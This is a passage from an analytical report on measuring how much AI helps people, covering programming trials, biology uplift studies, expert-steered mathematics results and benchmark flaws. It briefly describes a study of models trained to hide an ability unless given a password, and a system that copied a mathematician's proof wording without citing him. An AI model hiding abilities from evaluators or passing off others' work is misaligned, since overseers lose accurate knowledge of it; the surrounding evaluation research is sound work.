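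Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for extra reviewing. In the simplest version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration,

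output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort at the next stage. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people put in more effort too.

Unlike participants in a randomized trial, the developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they were starting a burst of work. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out, for example by running the same analysis on tools that don't use AI. They also studied mainly public code and could judge quality only indirectly. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps in most cases but no increase in the total use of apps in the three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

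Some of the problems AI causes fall on colleagues, and a developer's own account may leave them out. A developer who hands in work early and moves on may never learn how long someone else spent checking it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

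By late 2026 METR was trying a design that asks nobody to give up AI. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI, because there was only one task, and they had less reason to refuse to take part, because both groups had a capable model. But the pilot measured only the gain from one model to the other, on a single task that suits AI well enough to be worth testing, so it can't show how much either model helped compared with working without AI.

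## Expert warnings and measured help in biology

Researchers can measure how much AI helps programmers by having them do their real work with and without it. They cannot ask volunteers to attempt a biological attack, so policymakers have to rely on specialists' opinions and studies of safer substitute tasks.

### How a specialist reaches a warning

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test an unreleased chatbot. The chatbot's replies about a dangerous pathogen alarmed him so much that he went for a walk. He said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product.

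Relman reached his warning by comparing the chatbot's replies with what he already knew. His training let him tell which answers were sound and what someone might do with them. His report supports the claim that a model once produced answers a leading expert found dangerous. Policymakers also need to know how much further a person without that training would get with the chatbot than with a search engine. His test could not measure this because it included no such person.

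Another scientist judged that a long answer from a Google tool was partly inaccurate but could still significantly help someone with bad intentions. He knew enough to notice the errors, but a beginner might have relied on them.

The New York Times showed transcripts from several such scientists to seven experts. One called some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought certain answers could help skilled biologists, and the virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people. The companies replied that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Both the experts and the companies were estimating an effect that can't be measured from a transcript. The scientists had also chosen which conversations to share, and nobody gave the experts a comparable file that a patient person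 had compiled without AI.

Criminal cases also leave it unclear how much AI helped. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician they accused of trying to make a toxin, and an investigator said the physician had asked ChatGPT for advice. The case is evidence that people will try to use AI this way, but nobody knows how far he would have got without it.

### Plans on paper

Uplift studies provide the missing comparison by testing people with and without an LLM. The first prominent ones date from early 2024 and tested models that are now long obsolete. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM from 2023. Experts scored the plans for viability. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework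 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

OpenAI's study tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer restrictions, while RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to answer, so RAND's results partly reflected those refusals.

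Companies now report similar trials in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's 2025 trials showed notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

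Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of an unreleased model. It had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon. About 140 were in the biology part, and they had taken a college course in the subject but not finished a degree in it. One group planned with a search engine, another planned with the model, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones had involved the model.

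The researchers found no material uplift in biology. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equal at least 10% of the scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. A real gain of 8% of the scale would have failed that test, so the result doesn't mean the model gave no help.

Experts also rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biology cases. A specialist who read only those conversations might well have issued a warning, although the novices' plans were not materially better than plans made with a search engine. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions too, though more careful than a reaction to a single transcript.

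Release documents still include small written trials. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compares the help 20 novices got from its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model. The difference was not significant, and there was one large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A comparison of two models can't establish that, because both might help a great deal.

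### Hard questions with known answers

The largest measured gains come from tasks with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 novices, who worked for up to 13 hours on the longest ones, either with several LLMs or with the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with LLMs, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that LLMs made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

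On a virology test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, ahead of expert virologists at 22% and novices without LLMs at 5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study's sample was 57 people, but only ten, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 typically did one coding task each.

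The exception among the eight sets is a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without LLMs and 53% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LLMs would have helped novices search the literature, but they didn't need to search because they already had the paper.

Novices often did worse with the models than the models did by themselves. On a molecular biology test, the best LLM scored 49% alone, but novices with access to several LLMs scored 25%. Novices with LLMs were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

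### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

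The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures slightly favoured the LLM group. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 10% of the time. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though these results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, using a statistical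 model they fitted after seeing the data.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts. The planning figures come from Hong and colleagues. The last column divides the second rate by the first.

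| | Success with internet only | Success with LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's own planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they expected 30% of beginners to succeed without any AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

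The forecasters greatly overestimated the success rates, but the trial did not refute the ratios their forecasts imply. All four ratios in the table lie inside the trial's interval, which extends to 2.62. The trial is therefore a much stronger reason to revise beliefs about how well beginners do in a laboratory than beliefs about how much AI multiplies their chances.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached certain capabilities.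 The two surveys asked different questions of different panels, but the median estimate changed much more in response to a hypothetical advance than to a disappointing measured result.

### Why the laboratory result was so different

The obvious explanation is that the work depended on manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which makes sense if they mostly needed to see how an expert handles the equipment.

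Beginners may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, although people who used the LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Wrong advice mattered more than the first analysis suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the LLM group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing any work by hand. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who reached this step chose correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

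But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination of materials and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% of the 56. Some of the other 31 would presumably have failed at the manual work too. But choosing the materials required only a computer, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

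Participants with LLMs noticed that the help was limited. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think the models were less helpful, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. The programmers in METR's first trial, by contrast, continued to believe that AI had sped them up when it had not. The laboratory beginners may have judged better because a failed experiment is harder to overlook than a lost half-hour.

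Because the studies measure different things, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing their uplift figures directly. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. The 4.16 from the written tasks and the 0.79 from the laboratory don't contradict each other, because people can get much better at answering questions with little or no gain in completed laboratory work.

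### Two readings of a null result

People who think the alarm was overstated can point to the gap between tests and practice. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In a trial that summer, beginners who had o3 and several other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without them. One of the trial's organisers wrote in a post that this surprised most experts and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk (METR, 2026).

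Others reply that the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

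The counts show how much the trial can rule out. Let p be the success rate without LLMs and r the factor by which LLMs multiply it. The probability of five successes among 76 people and four among 77 is then proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁷¹ × (rp)⁴(1 − rp)⁷³.

If p takes its best-fitting value for each r, these counts are about 2.6 times as likely when LLMs make no difference (r = 1) as when they double success (r = 2). A reader who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give doubling a 28% chance. The counts are about 39 times as likely with no difference as with a fivefold gain. The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold gain but weak evidence against a doubling. If a doubling would matter for policy, a finding of "no significant difference" can't support the conclusion that the models were safe.

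The other objection is that the trial's results were out of date by the time they were published. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Benchmark testing can keep pace with releases. In autumn 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on OpenAI's newest model four days after getting access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model was highly capable on biology benchmarks but not distinctly better than earlier models. However, this kind of evidence proved a poor guide to laboratory success in 2025.

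METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. A later analysis of the notebooks gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

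Both readings can be right because they concern different claims. The typical forecaster overestimated what beginners would achieve with the models of mid-2025. That gives little reassurance about beginners using the models of late 2026, and it doesn't address Kuhn and Palacios's worry about trained people. The evidence on trained people consists mostly of written plans, such as those in Anthropic's trial. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

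## How much of an expert's success belongs to the expert

The biology trials mostly studied beginners. In one study, beginners with access to several models scored lower than the best of those models did alone. By contrast, the mathematicians and programmers who publish their successes are experts. They may get far more out of a model than most people would, so some of the success they report is due to their own skill.

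A skilled user can contribute by choosing and framing the problem, steering the model out of dead ends, and recognising the right answer among wrong ones. According to an OpenAI Academy article from March 2026, Terence Tao thinks much the same skills will be the hard parts of mathematics as AI makes routine problem-solving easy. He lists choosing the problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. These contributions don't make a correct proof less correct, but they affect what a reader can infer about how the model would perform for someone else.

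### Choosing, steering and recognising

An expert with a sense of which problems a model can solve will succeed more often than someone who picks problems at random, even with the same model. *QED* (2026) describes a test in which seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects, some with well-known and difficult open problems. The system received only the problem statements and its settings, so the experts could not guide its work, but they still chose the problems.

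How a problem is stated matters even when a computer checks the proof. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-writing system on formal statements of open conjectures. The system found a short disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture because whoever wrote the statement in Lean had left out a hypothesis. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* recounts how users of Thomas Bloom's website also had to settle what that problem meant.

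Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, guided ChatGPT extensively when he used it in October 2025 on a question about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov had proposed in 1983. Quanta Magazine reports that the model kept giving him incorrect proofs, but that the steps before the error were often useful. Ryu kept the correct parts and fed them back with a new prompt. After about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. This is good evidence of what Ryu and ChatGPT could do together, but someone who couldn't find the errors might have made no progress with the same model.

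Sometimes even the people involved can't divide the credit. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a special case of a conjecture in algebraic geometry. The proof was so clear that they saw how the general argument should go, and they sketched that argument for the model to complete. Vakil asked, "Who is that idea due to?"

Recognising a right answer can greatly raise a user's success rate. If a model is right on 10% of independent tries, 20 tries will include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. A user who can recognise a correct answer will then succeed 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a user who picks an answer at random. In DeepMind's first sweep of the Erdős problems, an even smaller share of the graded answers, 6.5%, was meaningfully correct (*LeanMarathon*, 2026).

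### Repeating a result without the hint

The best way to find out whether a user's contribution mattered is to repeat the work without it. Something close to this happened with the sum-product conjecture. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that when n is large, any set of n numbers has nearly n² different sums of two members, nearly n² different products of two members, or both. In May 2026 Thomas Bloom and three other mathematicians disproved this for real numbers. GPT-5.5 Pro also produced a disproof, but a user had given it OpenAI's unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach.

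Huang (2026) removed that hint in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*. Huang switched off web search and used three general prompts to have the model plan a proof, write it and review it. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it flagged the gap in its argument. The version Huang used dated from 23 April, before the human proof and the unit distance result that inspired that proof. The mathematical hint in the earlier session was therefore unnecessary, although a reader of that transcript could reasonably have thought it essential.

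Huang kept some helpful framing in the instructions, telling the model that the theorem had recently been proved and that mathematicians accepted it. The statement also revealed that the conjecture was false. Huang points out that a user who didn't know this could ask for both a proof and a disproof, which would take about twice as much computing. Seven successes in eight trials are compatible with a success rate from about 47% to over 99%, and that rate applies to a single problem, which Huang chose after others had solved it.

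### Who did what in "Claude's Cycles"

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, is among the most respected people in computing. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". But Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, not Knuth, had prompted the model.

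The problem concerns an m × m × m grid of points whose coordinates each run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, one for each coordinate. Each arrow raises its coordinate by 1, and m − 1 wraps round to 0. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. He had solved m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, so they had good reason to think that solutions existed for larger m too.

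Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to write up each exploration before starting the next. Claude completed 31 explorations in about an hour. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. In the 15th exploration, Claude grouped the points by the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every arrow leads from one group to the next. Searches then found solutions for particular sizes, but after the 25th exploration Claude concluded that searching alone wouldn't produce a general rule. In the 30th, it returned to a solution from the 20th and noticed that the choice at each point depended on only its group and one coordinate. The 31st produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

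Stappers tested the program on all odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd m. Knuth also showed that Claude's rule is one of exactly 760 rules of the same general form that work for every odd m. "Claude solved Knuth's problem" is a fair summary only if finding the rule counts as solving it, because Claude did not prove that the rule works and had no rule for even m.

Stappers's steering was mostly clerical. He restarted Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier results, and he had to remind it repeatedly to document its progress. Knuth mentions no mathematical hint for odd m. Recognising a promising answer was easy, because a short program can follow the three routes and check that they visit every point. However, when Stappers asked Claude to continue with even m, it got stuck and eventually couldn't run its own programs correctly.

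The even case was solved within days. In the 6 March revision of his note, Knuth reports that Stappers returned to it with Claude and suggested a search tool from Google, which found individual solutions in seconds but no general rule. Another friend, Ho Boon Suan, got a rule for even m from 8 upwards from GPT-5.3-codex. He then asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to prove it, pointing it to Knuth's note for context. It produced a 14-page proof, which Ho didn't edit and Knuth called "apparently flawless". A model had now proved a rule for even m, as Knuth had for odd m about a week earlier, though the model had his proof to learn from.

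In May, GPT-5.4 found three improvements to an older note of Knuth's. Knuth (2026) writes in *Recent News* that the model did so "with the coaching of" Stappers and Tomas Rokicki. His testimony is mostly about what a few gifted friends can get these models to do.

### Price and Barreto

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, who produced the solution to Problem 728, had little standing in mathematics. They found that GPT-5.2 made less progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto describing their remedy as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

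Price also checked answers by giving the chatbot's solution to a fresh session of the same chatbot, asking it to look for mistakes, and repeating this until he had something that looked workable. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are right, and that a check passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. After one check, half of the solutions that pass are right. A second, independent check raises this to 90%. But if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 50%. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final solutions himself, so Barreto helped him find people who could.

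Their most impressive result took much less work. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price gave Erdős Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon, without knowing its history. A chat log posted in a Hacker News thread by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, shows that his prompt was general. He told the model not to search the internet, said the exercise was testing its ability to craft creative proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model worked for 80 minutes. Price has said that another of his successes, Problem 851, took more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of model time.

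Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Each number a has the weight 1/(a log a). Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every number in a primitive set is large, the weights add up to at most about 1. Jared Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best previous bound, about 1.399.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents the new proof, which uses random paths in which each number divides the one before. Such a path can meet a primitive set at most once. If it passes through each large number a with probability about 1/(a log a), the sum of these probabilities over a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The new method divides n by a randomly chosen prime-power factor,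 picking each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, it goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each.

Tao said that the people who had tried the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". A specialist steering the model might have led it to make the same mistake. But specialists were essential afterwards. Barreto saw that the answer was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, contrasts this result with some of the pair's earlier ones, which mostly reused known techniques.

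| Result | Choosing and framing | Steering | Recognising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | Ryu, a specialist | Ryu, over several days | Ryu |
| Knuth's cycles, odd m | Knuth | Stappers, mostly reminders and restarts | A computer check, then Knuth's proof |
| Erdős Problem 1196 | Price, from a public list | Nobody | Barreto, then specialists |
| Sum-product conjecture | Huang, after others had solved it | Three general prompts | Huang |

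Hobbyists like these surprised Bloom by outdoing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups on his website until 20 May 2026, even though the companies had more advanced internal models. The number of attempts may partly explain this, but the website also gave hobbyists expertise they lacked. Bloom had already worked out the sensible version of each problem, and many people on the forum could judge an answer.

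People evidently didn't need mathematical standing to get new results from a public model, but somebody had to recognise those results. Bloom complains of 100-to-200-page papers in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human has read or will read. The people who produce these papers can use the same models as Price.

### Measured gains from elicitation

Some test results support Barreto's trick. Moalla and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro on six Erdős problems from DeepMind's May sweep. A single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with the same limit of $150 per attempt. The detailed prompts told the model not to give up just because a problem was open, but among other things they also described the tools and set rules for the proof, so encouragement can't explain all of the improvement. The mathematicians who tested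 AlphaEvolve also found that phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help, but they didn't know why.

Differences between scaffolds can be much larger. Moalla and colleagues compared their own system, h1, with others that used the same model.

| Model and test | Other scaffold | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 undergraduate competition problems | 18 solved | 69 solved |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 100 advanced algebra problems | 63 solved | 83 solved |
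| Gemini 3.1 Pro, six Erdős problems, one attempt | 36% | 69% |
| The same, best of ten attempts | 82% | 83% |

The scaffold in the first row made the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed checks stopped at an invalid reference to Lean's library. On one problem it ran 287 checks for $20 without success, while h1 solved the same problem for 15 cents. Someone who saw only the failed run could easily have blamed the model.

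In the last two rows, the other scaffold was DeepMind's basic agent, whose success rate rose from 36% with one attempt to 82% with ten. If every attempt at every problem had had a 36% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower mainly because the agent failed to solve one particular problem of the six in 90% of its sets of ten attempts. Ten attempts help this much only because Lean identifies a correct proof automatically. If the proofs were in ordinary prose, a person would have to find the correct one.

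Many of these comparisons use one run of each system. Moalla and colleagues say that most of their claims are existence claims, which one run with a verified proof is enough to establish.

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities worry about missing what a skilled user could achieve. In early guidelines, METR (2024) told evaluators to give a model the best available tools and scaffolding, then judge which remaining failures further work would fix. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise calls for tests at the upper limit of a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) offers a way to check such methods. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, so they knew in advance what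 a good method should find.

There is less direct evidence on whether experienced users succeed more. Neither Potts and Sudhof's chatbot conversations nor OpenAI's early biology study with GPT-4 settles the question.

### From the best result to the usual one

Suppose one user in 100 can get a model to succeed at some task 80% of the time, and everyone else manages 10%. The average success rate is then 10.7%. An expert who reports 80% is telling the truth, and 80% is the relevant figure for judging what a determined and capable person could do with the model, such as find a new proof or break into a network. But 10.7% is a much better guide to what the model will do for a profession or an economy. Randomized trials and usage data from ordinary users are the right evidence for that broader effect, though they can miss what the best users achieve.

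How long the gap lasts depends on which of the expert's contributions produced it. The advantage from skilled steering seems to be shrinking fast. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported that three general-purpose models had each resolved 22% to 30% of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures in a single run. DeepMind's specialised system had resolved 9% of them in May, at a similar cost per solution.

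Newer models also make up for simpler scaffolds. On 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, a hand-designed system called MerLean proved ten and the simpler h1 proved nine when both used Claude Opus 4.7. With the next version of the model, h1 proved 13. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that MerLean would probably have improved too, but a user of h1 only had to change models to surpass MerLean's earlier result.

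People can also fail to notice an ability in a product that anyone can buy. GPT-5.5 Pro was able to disprove the sum-product conjecture in April, but Huang's trials only came out in July. Ordinary customers may still get worse results than the model is capable of. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 algebra problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, which was the weaker scaffold. It solved 73 with better Lean tools, and h1 solved 83.

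The ability to choose good problems and recognise right answers may spread more slowly. Lean has made correct proofs easy to recognise, at least when the formal statement is right, but most work has no such checker. On his news page, Knuth celebrates the improvements that his friends got by coaching GPT-5.4, but he also announces a temporary moratorium on reports of errors in his books. The rise of AI has brought him more reports than he can handle, and somebody still has to read each one to check whether it is right.

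## What standard tests miss, and tests built on expert judgement

Most benchmarks set tasks that a computer can mark, so they don't need expert readers and are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But the scores can mislead, just as testimony can, as experts have found by reading answers that a computer had passed. People who distrust testimony still often treat the scores as a neutral standard.

### How benchmark scores mislead

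When models score close to full marks on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation, and it also affects the safety tests that AI companies run internally. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 leaves later models only two points to gain. If one model would get 96% of such questions right and another 99%, the second would make a quarter as many mistakes, but on a 50-question test the first would still do at least as well about one time in four.

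A plain percentage also treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson contrast this with item response theory, which the designers of many school tests use. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

σ(aθ − b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. Two models with the same percentage can have different abilities on this account, because they missed different questions.

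Some questions are also faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets the code as it was before the fix and writes a patch, and automatic tests check whether the patch works. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. In a later audit, OpenAI explained that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a patch that solves the problem in another way.

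Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. Every fix in SWE-bench Verified comes from a public project, so any of the 500 solutions could be in a model's training data. OpenAI compares this to showing students the exam beforehand. Jenne and colleagues note that two newer mathematics benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, draw on recent papers to avoid this problem. Even a new question may resemble one with a published answer. In the June round of First Proof, three systems solved an unpublished geometry problem, all by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar theorem. One system copied his terminology and labels without citing him.

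Test designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score. Benchmarks in Leipzig has 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, each with a unique, well-defined answer. A computer can check such answers instantly, but mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs, which a computer usually can't check unless they are written in a formal language like Lean. In programming, short repairs are easier to test than large changes. The original human fixes in one sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in a harder set of tasks METR had studied earlier.

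### Would maintainers accept the code?

That sample comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which directly checks whether benchmark results hold outside the benchmark. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

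The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

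The gap is less certain than METR's intervals suggest, because METR treated the 68% as exact when calculating them. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The model with 34% would then have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%.

METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the patch after comments, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Still, the gap makes it less surprising that experienced developers in METR's early 2025 trial took longer when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified alone.

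Automatic tests pass some code that maintainers would refuse and fail some code that works. These errors push a score in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for any given model.

### CASP and a ten-year-old problem

Protein scientists have long had a test that combines fresh questions with independent assessors. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, the organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams submit predicted shapes, and assessors who see only a group number compare them with the laboratory results. The main score is

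GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4.

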